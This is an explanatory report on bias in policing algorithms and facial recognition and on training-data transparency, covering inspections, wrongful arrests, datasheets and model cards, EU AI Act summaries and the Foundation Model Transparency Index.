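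### The discontinued programmes in Chicago and Los Angeles

Chicago's Strategic Subject List estimated a person's risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, evaluated an early version from 2013 that named 426 people. They found no sign that the list protected those people, who were about as likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide as similar people not on it. However, those on the list were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggested that officers had used the list to find suspects after shootings.

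Using the scores to decide whom to look at first makes the system's accuracy difficult to check, because officers will arrest more people with high scores even if equally guilty people with low scores go free.

Chicago's inspector general, an independent city watchdog, reviewed the programme in January 2020, after the police had stopped using it, and criticised the reliability of the scores, the training of officers and the controls on who could see the results. The inspector general also warned that, because of the models, people could face consequences for arrests that had never led to a conviction. A wrongful arrest could therefore raise a person's risk of further police attention.

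Los Angeles chose individuals differently, in a programme called LASER. Staff gave people points for things such as gang membership, previous violent crimes and being on parole, and added a point for each recent contact with the police. This scoring rule builds in a feedback loop, which can arise without machine learning. Suppose two people start with 15 points, and officers visit only one of them because of a small difference in how staff read their files. After three visits, that person has 18 points and is a higher priority, although neither has done anything new.

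The Los Angeles police commission's inspector general reported in March 2019 that staff had selected and tracked people inconsistently. Nearly half of those labelled "chronic offenders" had no more than one arrest for a violent crime. The review also examined PredPol and could not establish whether it had reduced crime, partly because of problems with the data on how long officers spent in the marked areas. The correction proposed for the urn model, which discounts crimes that patrols discover, would need the same kind of patrol log.

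The department ended LASER in 2019 and PredPol in 2020. The police chief attributed the decision to end PredPol to pandemic budget cuts, so it wasn't an official finding of bias. The reviews in both cities mostly examined management, data quality and effectiveness. They gave reason to doubt that the programmes worked, but did not estimate how much more often the systems wrongly targeted one racial group than another.

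PredPol renamed itself Geolitica and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the company behind the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, hired some of Geolitica's staff and sells its own software for directing patrols. Amnesty International reported in 2025 that about three-quarters of British police forces had used some form of predictive policing. Predictive policing has therefore outlasted its best-known product, although the United States has no national register of the forces using it in 2026.

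### The inspection of face searches in England and Wales

The laboratory findings on the Police National Database did not show whether biased searches had harmed anyone. In December 2025 the APCC, the association of Britain's elected police and crime commissioners, said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design". According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, the government then asked HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, to examine whether the bias had affected people.

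The inspectorate's report, published on 11 November 2026, covered retrospective searches, in which police compare a saved image with a database, but not live cameras. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage, says inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some users had also searched with blurred pictures or pictures containing several faces, whereas the laboratory tests used clear photographs.

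The inspection weakens the argument by the government and police leaders that trained staff and manual checks would stop the algorithm's bias from influencing investigations. Some investigators "didn't know that [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". Others acted on a possible match without looking for enough supporting evidence. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on the results that they took inappropriate action.

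*Facial recognition technology* (2026), by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, gives the inspectorate's figures for the year to 31 March 2026. Police made 291,341 searches, and 74 percent of them, about 216,000, returned at least one possible match for an officer to assess.

The 74 percent is the share of searches that returned a list of possible matches, whether or not the right person was on it, so it doesn't measure accuracy. Even software that always finds a person who is in the database could produce this figure in different ways. If 74 of 100 people searched for are in the database and the software returns nothing for the other 26, every list contains the right person. But if only 50 are in the database and the software returns wrong faces for 24 of the others, almost a third of the lists contain only the wrong people. To distinguish these cases, police would have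 to record what happened after each search and how they confirmed the person's identity.

CaraComp reports that some forces failed to log their use of facial recognition, so a person could become a suspect without any record of the reason. Missing records also limit what an inspection can find out about harm. If an officer doesn't record that a face search started an investigation, people later reviewing wrongful arrests may blame a mistaken witness or a careless detective and never examine the algorithm.

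Inspectors also found that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. Keeping them exposes the people pictured to some risk of a false match in every later search. If police had arrested one group without good reason more often than others, the retained images would prolong the effect of those arrests, even if the algorithm made errors at the same rate for everyone.

### Audits by the data protection regulator

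The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, has separately audited how police handle the images and results. Its *why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (March 2026) describes audits of retrospective searches in Leicestershire and live cameras in Essex. Essex Police had paused its live cameras because of the risks of inaccuracy and bias, which shows that a force can respond to such risks before anyone proves that an individual was harmed.

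By August the regulator had audited five forces. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that compliance was inconsistent, and higher for live cameras than for retrospective searches. This may be because a live deployment is a planned public operation, while detectives run retrospective searches as part of routine work. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* says the regulator's report of 18 August also called for clear senior oversight of the staff who use the technology.

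These audits can reveal missing records or unclear responsibilities, but they don't measure how often searches return the wrong person for each ethnic group. A force could keep excellent records and still use a biased system, but nobody can measure bias in its everyday searches without good records.

Records of live use can be misleading too. Bot Mutiny reports that police in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces in a five-month trial, made 122 arrests and had nine incorrect alerts. As with the Metropolitan Police's figures, the error rate is far smaller as a share of faces scanned than as a share of alerts. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated it. Neither rate shows whether the nine people came disproportionately from one group.

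### From a false match to a wrongful arrest

The arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit in January 2020 shows how several human decisions can follow one error by an algorithm. A man had stolen watches from a shop in October 2018, and a security camera had recorded him. Williams, who is Black, had nothing to do with the theft. The case developed in five steps:

1. A Michigan State Police examiner searched a database with a dim still from the video. The software returned an old driving licence photograph of Williams as a candidate. This was the algorithm's error.
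2. The examiner selected that photograph and sent it to Detroit police as a lead. The accompanying report warned that it was not a positive identification and did not justify an arrest.
3. Detroit police put the photograph in a line-up with five others. They showed it to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not been in the shop during the theft. She picked Williams.
4. A detective used her identification to obtain an arrest warrant.
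5. Officers arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his family, and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

The third step depended on the first, although it looked like independent confirmation. The software had selected Williams because his face resembled the one in the video, and the contractor then compared his face with the same video. If a search finds an innocent person who looks like the offender, a witness is also more likely to choose that person from a line-up. Evidence that didn't depend on his appearance, such as where he was at the time or whether he had any of the watches, could have exposed the mistake.

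A more accurate algorithm might have prevented the first step. Even with the same software, the examiner or the detectives could have prevented the arrest at any of the next three steps. Detroit accepted part of this reasoning when it settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024. Its police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face search, or because of a line-up that follows a search without other evidence against the person.

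One British police force has treated human review as a reason to discount the algorithm's part in an arrest. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* describes how Thames Valley Police wrongfully arrested a man named Choudhury. In a letter to him, the force acknowledged that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", but concluded that the case did not involve racial profiling because officers had assessed the images themselves.

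That conclusion doesn't follow, because the officers compared two faces that the software had already found similar, so their judgment was not independent of its error. They may not have intended to treat Choudhury differently because of his race, but a system that produces more false matches for one group will still present officers with more innocent people from that group. Investigators can't establish from a single arrest that race caused a particular match. They would have to show that the software makes such errors more often for people like the person arrested, under similar conditions.

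### How many wrongful arrests there have been

A wrong match can lead to much worse than a night in custody. CaraComp has also reported on a grandmother who spent six months in jail after being wrongly matched.

The Federation of American Scientists counted nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. That count is a minimum, because it includes a case only if someone discovers that police used face recognition, establishes that they arrested the wrong person and makes both facts public. Police reports may mention a witness's identification but omit the search that produced the suspect. Some defendants accept a plea deal before their lawyers learn of the search. Others go free within hours and never find out why officers suspected them. Choudhury learned the reason only after filing a complaint.

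An error rate also can't be calculated reliably, because American police forces don't report nationally how many arrests follow face searches. The number of known cases therefore can't show that wrongful arrests are rare. It also can't show how much more often they happen to Black people, because publicity and access to a lawyer affect which cases become known.

### Whom officers choose to scan

In South Wales, there is an ethnic disparity in whom police officers select for face scans, before the algorithm produces any result. Officers can photograph a person with a smartphone and use NEC's NeoFace software to compare the picture with custody photographs and other images. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) reports figures that the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained under freedom of information law. In 2025, officers scanned 257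 adults and 14 children, including two children under 10. People from ethnic minorities made up 24 percent of those selected but about 7 percent of the area's population.

If the 24 percent applies to all 271 people, about 65 were from ethnic minorities. Selection in proportion to population would have given about 19. Relative to their numbers, people from ethnic minorities were about four times as likely as white people to be scanned:

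(24 ÷ 7) ÷ (76 ÷ 93) = 4.2

Population may be the wrong comparison, because more than half of the scans were of people whom officers suspected of a crime, or who were unlawfully at large or in breach of bail. People from ethnic minorities accounted for 11 percent of arrests in the area. Replacing 7 and 93 in the formula with 11 and 89 lowers the ratio to about 2.6, so differences in arrests explain at most some of the disparity. Chance is unlikely to explain the rest, since 11 percent of 271 is only about 30 people. But arrests are also police decisions, and if they are biased, comparing scans with arrests makes the choice of whom to scan look fairer than it is.

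The figures don't show that each scan was unjustified. A scan can help an innocent person, for example by showing that an officer mistook them for someone wanted. To judge how officers chose whom to scan, a reviewer would need to know what the officer saw before taking the picture and how often scans of each group led to a correct match. If officers scanned minorities on weaker grounds, those scans would probably find wanted people less often.

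The effects of unequal selection and unequal error rates multiply. If the software were equally accurate for everyone, people from ethnic minorities in South Wales would still have about four times as many false matches per resident, because officers scan them more. If its false positive rate for them were also three times as high, they would have about twelve times as many. Retraining the software could remove the hypothetical threefold difference, but removing the fourfold one would require a change in how officers choose whom to scan. South Wales Police said the figures raised "concerns about disproportionality" and that it was reviewing its approach.

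## What outsiders would need to know to find a bias

South Wales Police lost a court case in 2020 partly because the force had never satisfied itself that its live face recognition software was free of bias. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment, *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), an officer had reviewed 290 alerts from about a year of deployments and found that 82 were correct and 208 were wrong. The wrong alerts involved 124 men and 84 women, and the officer concluded that he had seen no bias.

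The figures couldn't support that conclusion, because nobody knew how many men and women had walked past the cameras. If three men passed for every two women, the false positive rates for men and women were almost equal. If equal numbers passed, the men's rate was about 1.5 times the women's, and if four men passed for every woman, the women's rate was 2.7 times the men's. The figures on ethnicity were even less useful, since only about three wrong alerts involved people the officer did not class as white north European. The system almost immediately deleted any face that didn't produce an alert, to protect passers-by, so the force could not recover the missing totals.

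The vendor, NEC, also kept the software's training data secret, saying that its exact make-up and sources were commercially sensitive. It gave only general assurances, for example that the data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces. Anil Jain, a computer scientist whose evidence supported the claim, replied that the police could not assess bias without knowing the demographic make-up of the training data. The judges did not settle that technical dispute. They accepted that NEC's secrecy might be understandable, but ruled that the police still had their own duty to look into possible discrimination.

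### What to disclose for each kind of bias

Knowing the demographic make-up of the training data would help outsiders find only some kinds of bias. To detect label bias, they need to know who labelled the examples, what instructions the annotators had and how often they disagreed. They also need to know what the annotators could see, because in the 2019 experiment with tweets, the labels changed when annotators learned the likely dialect.

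To find selection bias, outsiders need to know how the records came to exist. A file of burglaries and a file of drug arrests may have the same columns, but most burglary records come from victims' reports, while most drug arrest records come from police activity. With pretraining text, the documents that were removed matter as much as those that remain. Researchers could measure how much African American English a blocklist removed from the C4 corpus only because they could compare the corpus before and after filtering.

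| Source of bias | What to disclose | What an outsider could then check |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Annotators' backgrounds, instructions and available context; each person's label | Whether annotators disagree more about one dialect, or one group of annotators loses most votes |
| Selection of posts | Search terms, dates, languages, share from user reports, discarded posts | Whether some groups' posts entered the data mainly because they contained slurs |
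| Selection of police records | Share of incidents that patrols discovered, patrol logs, periods of unlawful policing | Whether extra patrols produced the extra recorded crime |
| Pretraining text | Sources and their shares, filters and their settings, counts and samples of removed text | Whether a filter removes one dialect or subject more often |
| Deployed system | Threshold, version, number of cases scored, error rates by group, dates of changes | Whether there is a gap at the setting in use, and whether an update changed it |

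### Datasheets, data statements and model cards

Researchers proposed three standard documents in 2018 that cover much of this table. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrows its idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its properties and recommended uses. The datasheet has more than fifty questions about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, processing, suitable uses and maintainers. Creators are supposed to read the questions before they collect any data, so that they can still change their plans. When Gebru and colleagues tested the questions on product teams at two technology companies, the teams tended to skip legal and ethical questions that were grouped together, so the researchers spread them through the document.

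*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) presents a document designed for language datasets. The document records how the curators chose the texts, which variety of the language the texts contain, and the age, gender, ethnicity, native language and economic status of the writers and annotators. A newer version, in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements* (McMillan-Major and Bender, 2024), adds sections on processing, limitations and maintenance.

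One of their original examples is a real collection of about 19,000 tweets labeled for hate speech. The curators had searched for contentious terms, some from feminist Facebook groups. About 23 percent of the tweets were reactions to an Australian cooking show, and the racist tweets in the collection were mostly about Islam. A developer could see from these details that a classifier trained on the collection might do badly with other kinds of racism.

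The collection's 16 expert annotators are the activists who labeled one of the five datasets that Davidson and colleagues compared. Eleven were white Europeans, none gave their ethnicity as Black, and only one spoke English natively, along with Danish. A classifier trained on their labels flagged Black-aligned tweets as sexist twice as often as white-aligned ones. The data statement would have given a developer a reason to test whether the classifier treated dialects differently, though it doesn't prove that the annotators' backgrounds caused the disparity.

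A model card describes the finished model in one or two pages. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) recommends stating the model's intended uses, decision thresholds and error rates, both for each group and for combinations of groups. It illustrates the need for combinations with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges saw that the company hired women and Black people, but missed that the women were white secretaries and the Black employees were men in factories. Similarly, a card for the Cognitec algorithm that reported race and sex separately would hide that nearly all the false positives among Black volunteers came from searches for women.

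Model cards are weaker on training data. The template says details "may not be possible to provide in practice" and asks for at least the distribution of relevant groups, so developers also need a datasheet or data statement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations refuse to register any training dataset without a datasheet.

### A datasheet for an invented dataset

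The table gives shortened answers to some of the datasheet's questions for an imaginary toxicity dataset.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To train a classifier that flags toxic posts on a social network |
| Contents | 50,000 English posts from January to June 2025 |
| Sampling | 40,000 posts containing at least one of 60 offensive words, and 10,000 random posts |
| Groups identified | None |
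| Who did the work | 120 American crowdworkers, at $15 an hour |
| Labelling | Three workers read the text of each post, and the majority decided |
| Known errors or noise | All three workers agreed on 71 percent of posts |
| Original data kept | The posts, but only the majority label for each |
| Unsuitable uses | Removing posts without human review |

The datasheet's answer about sampling points to a likely selection bias. Suppose that 2 percent of the network's posts are in African American English, and that these posts contain one of the 60 words five times as often as other posts do. They will make up about 9 percent of the posts found by searching, and most of the classifier's training examples in the dialect will contain offensive words. A reader could suspect this from the datasheet and ask for the word list.

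The datasheet would miss label bias. If the workers wrongly labelled 20 percent of harmless posts in the dialect as toxic, but only 5 percent of other harmless posts, every answer in the table could stay the same. The 71 percent agreement is also weak evidence against label bias, because three workers who misread a post in the same way count as agreeing.

Gebru and colleagues' standard questions don't explicitly ask about annotators' backgrounds, instructions or rates of disagreement, although they suggest adding questions for particular fields. A data statement might show that only three of the 120 workers spoke the dialect. That would be a good reason to investigate, but measuring the error would require giving a sample of posts to a second group of annotators or running paired tests on the trained classifier.

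### Three levels of access

Publication lets anyone use the information, including a journalist, a defendant's lawyer or a small website choosing a moderation service. It also cannot be undone, so it suits facts that would do little harm if misused.

Vetted researchers can study data that the public can't see, under security and privacy conditions, and publish their findings. How well this works depends largely on who vets them. *Sufficiently detailed?* (Warso, Gahntz and Keller, 2024), a proposal for summaries of training data under EU law, describes criticism that AI companies' own access programmes are narrow, poorly funded and not independent enough. Some researchers who test models outside such programmes fear that the company will suspend their accounts or take legal action. An independent body could choose the researchers instead of the companies doing so.

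Confidential access is for regulators, official laboratories, auditors and courts. They can examine the most sensitive material, but the public has to trust their conclusions. The ICO's audits of police face recognition worked roughly like this. The regulator examined individual forces and planned to publish lessons for all of them. The British government also intends to create an independent body to monitor such systems and enforce standards, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026).

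### What delay cost in the Police National Database case

The bias in the Police National Database's face searches shows what can happen when knowledge stays inside government. Most of the dates below come from two ministerial answers to Parliament, the Home Office's *Biometrics* (2025) and a later answer on Parallel Parliament. The others come from Wilding and Boffey, the Home Office's summary of the test, and the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

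| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Home Office tests find more false positives for women than for men, and differences between racial groups |
| Winter 2023 | The Home Office commissions independent testing |
| March 2024 | The Home Office agrees contracts with the testers |
| September 2024 | Police chiefs learn of the laboratory's findings and then raise the threshold |
| October 2024 | Ministers learn of the bias; police chiefs restore the lower threshold |
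| April 2025 | The laboratory delivers its final report |
| October 2025 | The laboratory updates the report for publication |
| Late November 2025 | The data protection regulator learns of the bias |
| 4 December 2025 | The Home Office publishes the report |

The sources differ on two dates. One minister said the Home Office received the first findings in March 2024, while the other said it received them between March and October. The APCC said publication was on 5 December, but the Home Office's page and a third answer on Parallel Parliament give 4 December.

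The public therefore learned of the bias almost 14 months after ministers did, and about eight months after the final report. The Home Office puts police searches at about 25,000 a month, which implies roughly 275,000 between January and November 2025. Nobody has published how many of these led officers to question an innocent person. But during that time a suspect's lawyer had no public test results to cite, and the regulator didn't know about the problem, so it could not investigate.

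The delay also postponed the search for victims. The government announced an inspection when it published the report, and the inspectors reported about 11 months later. If ministers had requested the inspection in October 2024 and it had taken just as long, its results would have been available by September 2025.

The regulator, the ICO, could have received a draft of the findings in confidence before they were published in April 2025. There was a case for delaying publication, because early findings can be wrong and the Home Office was still discussing these with the laboratory, but that was not a good reason to keep them from the regulator. The ICO called it "disappointing" that nobody had told it earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

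### Objections to disclosure

Companies often object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. This is a weak reason to withhold error rates, which show how well a product works but not how to build it. The Home Office chose the replacement for Cognitec's algorithm partly by running bidders' software in its own test environment, and a buyer can do that without seeing the training data. The exact sources and proportions of the training data are more sensitive, so confidential access is better for those. Warso and colleagues argue that trade secrecy shouldn't be a blanket excuse, and propose public summaries that give the main sources without every technical detail.

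Privacy is a more serious problem, because training data can contain private messages, custody photographs or posts that reveal someone's religion. Researchers may also need to know people's race or sexuality to measure a gap, but careful developers avoid collecting that information. Publishing totals protects most people, although totals can still identify someone in a small group of annotators. Bender and Friedman suggest giving ranges and asking annotators for permission. Vetted researchers could study individual records in a secure setting. Another solution is to test with volunteers, as the National Physical Laboratory did using photographs collected for an earlier study. Because the testers knew who the volunteers were, they had the totals that South Wales Police lacked.

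No form of access fully answers the copyright objection. Listing sources makes it easier for authors to sue a developer, and Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that datasheets can create legal risks. Confidential access reduces the risk of being sued, and an auditor looking for bias would usually need to know the mix of dialects and subjects more than the book titles. But if the developer copied works unlawfully, the risk is that the copyright owners will find out and make valid claims. Warso and colleagues say that one purpose of disclosure is to help authors find out, so the developer's interest in secrecy conflicts directly with the authors' rights.

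Platforms have a good reason not to publish exact thresholds and word lists. If a user can see a classifier's scores and knows that the platform removes posts above 0.80, he can reword an insult until it scores 0.79. The platform could instead publish its error rates by group and show the thresholds to vetted researchers or auditors. The argument for secrecy is much weaker for police searches of saved images. Someone already caught on camera can't lower his similarity score by learning the threshold, yet the Home Office and police chiefs refused to disclose it.

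Finally, some collections are too big for anyone to read. Reading the filtered version of C4 at one document a minute, without breaks, would take nearly 700 years. Random samples work for common features but not for rare ones. Only about eight in 10,000 documents in that version were classified as African American English, so a sample of 1,000 would probably contain one or none. Researchers have built search indexes for large collections, and a developer could let vetted researchers use one without publishing the documents.

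Detailed documentation is also hard to produce for many datasets. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) includes full datasheets for only three datasets, one of them COMPAS, and uses a shorter format called a data brief for its larger survey, where full datasheets were impractical. Strict requirements could also have unintended effects. Bender and Friedman imagine that if conferences rejected papers without a complete data statement, researchers from poorly represented regions would publish less, and others would reuse old datasets because they could copy the existing statements.

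### Whether transparency is necessary, and whether it is enough

Outsiders can find some biases without seeing the training data. Researchers found large gaps in commercial moderation services just by sending them text, and the National Physical Laboratory found the gap in Cognitec's algorithm by running searches. Jain also seems to have asked for too much when he treated the make-up of the training data for NEC's software as a minimum requirement, because a laboratory test in 2023 measured the software's errors without that information. *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*, a police summary, emphasises the settings at which there were no significant differences between groups, but at lower thresholds most of the false alerts were for Black volunteers. NEC's assurances about its training data could all have been true, since balanced data doesn't guarantee equal error rates.

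Such tests still require some disclosure. Anyone can sign up for a commercial moderation service, but researchers can't search the Police National Database without official permission. Researchers also need to know which version and threshold the operator uses, or they may test a setting that nobody uses. And they find only the gaps they think to look for. A tester who had read the data statement about the cooking show would know to try racist posts about subjects other than Islam.

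Testing outputs is least informative for crime forecasting, because the forecasts alone can't show whether a neighbourhood has more crime or only more police. An outsider needs the patrol logs, the origin of each record and, ideally, a measure of crime that doesn't come from the police. Knowing the data is also important for choosing a remedy, because adding examples won't correct biased labels and relabelling won't restore text that a filter removed.

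Disclosure isn't enough either. Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet doesn't prove what a dataset contains, so someone has to check it. Even a complete description can miss a bias passed on through synthetic text that looks innocuous. Correct information also changes little if the people who have it return to the biased setting, as police chiefs did in October 2024. When the regulator finally learned of the bias, it asked the Home Office for "urgent clarity" within about two weeks.

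## What laws require and what developers publish

The European Union's AI Act requires anyone who releases a general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of the data used to train it. General-purpose models can do many different tasks, and include large language models. The requirement doesn't cover a classifier built only to detect toxic posts or an algorithm built only to match faces. But some platforms now use general language models as moderators, so the summaries could help outsiders work out where an AI moderator's biases came from.

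### The EU's summary of training content

Developers must fill in a template from the European Commission, the EU's executive. In the first part, they identify the model, list the types of content it was trained on and give a broad range for the amount of each. They also describe the data's general characteristics, including language and demographic coverage, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*.

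In the second part, developers name the large public datasets they used and describe any private datasets, user data and synthetic data. If they collected text from websites themselves, they list their crawlers (the programs that collect pages), the collection dates and the top 10 percent of the internet domains they took content from. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. In the third part, developers explain how they respected copyright holders' refusals and removed illegal content.

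The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. A year later, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce it, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 don't need a summary until 2 August 2027.

The Commission says the summaries should help people with "legitimate interests" to exercise their rights. Its main example is copyright, but it also lists data protection and non-discrimination. Open Future, a European organisation that had proposed a more demanding template, welcomed this broad list but complained in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission had replaced the exact figures in its proposal with approximate ranges. The Commission did this to protect trade secrets.

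### What the template leaves out

Although non-discrimination is one of the official purposes, the template omits most of what someone looking for bias would need. Developers must explain how they removed illegal content, but they don't have to describe word lists or quality classifiers that remove legal text. They also don't have to say who rated the model's answers during post-training or what instructions the raters had. Developers may add these details voluntarily.

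The list of domains would not show a filter's effects either. The blocklist used for C4 removed a disproportionate amount of text in African American English, but it removed individual pages, so a website that lost a third of its pages could still be on the list. The list also leaves out nine-tenths of the domains, probably including small community sites. WilmerHale adds that the template doesn't make clear whether developers should rank domains by file size, number of words or something else.

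The template is even less informative about moderation models that a company builds from somebody else's general model. If the company changes the model enough to count as the developer of a new one, its summary needs to cover only the data used for the changes. For example, Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety is based on Google's Gemma 3. Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025, so a summary of Gemma 3's training text isn't due until August 2027. Any bias in that text could affect moderation decisions long before outsiders have even a general description of the text.

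### How researchers graded the summaries

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, February 2026) presents a method for grading the summaries. Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and Gahntz works at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Gahntz had co-written the 2024 proposal on what the summaries should contain, so the graders were not neutral about how much developers should disclose.

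The researchers reviewed seven earlier studies of documentation and data quality and selected six criteria. Four of these, clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, make up a grade for transparency. The other two, accessibility and comprehension, make up a grade for usefulness, which reflects whether a reader could act on the information. They then wrote 242 detailed checks, of which 46 concern data collected from websites and 17 concern data processing.

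ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* reports that an exhaustive search found only five training data summaries published by 12 January 2026. They came from four developers, all with small or open-source models. OpenAI had released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty to publish them began, and Google had released Gemini 3 in November. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) notes that both companies had published only very brief descriptions of their training data.

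More summaries appeared as enforcement approached. AI Accountability Lab had found 39 by early August, and its public tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 by December. The lab had graded 64 of them, and only 15 received a B or better for transparency. The table shows some of the grades.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
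| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The tracker also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but had none that the lab could find. Some of these summaries may exist, because developers often put them in obscure places. OpenAI's, for example, was on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation.

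AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes common faults in the summaries. No developer had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most developers said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which edition. Without knowing the edition, a researcher can't download the same pages and count how often a dialect or a group appears. Some wording was too vague to establish what a developer had done. For instance, Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content.

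The AI Office has not adopted the lab's grades as a legal standard, so a poor grade doesn't prove that a developer broke the law. The lab designed its checks around the template and the rights of people whose work or personal data developers use, so a developer can get a good grade without giving outsiders enough information to find a bias. For example, it could answer every question in the template clearly without mentioning a filter that removes harmless text about gay people.

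### One summary, item by item

The answers in the table come from *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, for which Maynard collected and compared summaries from seven developers. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. The answers contain little information about bias, as OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5, one of its 2026 models, shows. On the tracker, that summary has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

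| Item | OpenAI's answer | What a reader could learn about bias |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | Nothing about whose text it was |
| Other content | Images, audio and video | Nothing about who appears in it |
| Public datasets | Used | Very little, since every developer in the comparison used them |
| User data | Used, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex | A possible selection bias, but not its size |

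The answer about user data is the most informative. People who use ChatGPT and Codex, a programming tool, are not a random sample of the public, so readers have reason to suspect that the data over-represents some groups. But the answer doesn't show whether user data was 0.1 percent or 30 percent of the total, or which groups wrote it.

The reported size of the training text is nearly useless for comparing models. The template has only three ranges for text, and the middle one extends from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a factor of 10,000. GPT-5.5 and SmolLM3, a far smaller model, are both in the top range.

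A reader also can't detect label bias from this summary, because the template has no question about the people who rated or labelled examples. Filtering bias is equally hidden, because a developer that kept all legal text and one that discarded every page containing a blocklisted word could give identical answers to the four items in the table.

Some open models are easier to investigate. Maynard reports that the developers of Apertus, SmolLM3 and the Polish model Bielik used no user data, bought no commercial licences and didn't crawl the web themselves. If a model was trained only on public datasets and its developer names them exactly, a researcher can download the text and examine it, as Deas and colleagues did with C4. The summary is then useful mainly for finding the data.

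*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares rules like this one to nutrition labels on food and argues that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work. The GPT-5.5 summary supports this criticism, because the amount of text is easy for a developer to state and for an official to check off, but isn't needed to find a biased filter.

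### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that the office wrote to more than 30 companies, mainly about security and copyright. A request is not a finding that a company broke the law. The AI Accountability Lab, citing the news outlet Euractiv, says the AI Office is also investigating whether developers have complied with the duty to publish summaries.

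Checking that the summaries are true will be harder than checking that they exist. WilmerHale says the Commission won't audit the training content itself, although it can act on complaints or on alerts from a panel of independent experts. If a developer falsely denies using a source, this may go undetected until an insider comes forward. The AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help, but its capacity is limited. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

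### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is broader than the EU summaries, which are one document for each model. Researchers at Stanford and other universities use the index to score what large AI companies disclose. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. They asked the companies to report on their practices and gathered the information themselves for the six they scored without a report. Each company could then respond to its draft scores.

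Twenty of the indicators concern data, and some require more disclosure than the EU template. To meet all twenty, a company would have to explain how it carried out each step of data processing, including its filters. It would also have to publish the instructions it gave to people who wrote examples and list the languages and subject areas in its data. The indicator on data workers covers their pay, location and legal protections, but none of the indicators covers annotators' dialects or backgrounds.

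Companies scored an average of 40.7 out of 100 in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about topics including training data, computing power and the effects of their models after release. On training data, they tended to score poorly both on how they acquired it and on its properties, such as its size and languages. This was also the pattern in 2023 and 2024.

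The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell sharply in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes in the test, since the researchers replaced many of the indicators in 2025 and included companies such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time. But companies that took part in both years also did worse. Meta lost 29 points, Mistral 37 and OpenAI 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon lost between 2 and 6. Changes in the indicators could explain the small losses more easily than the large ones. Some companies also withheld facts they had once published. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but didn't do so in 2025.

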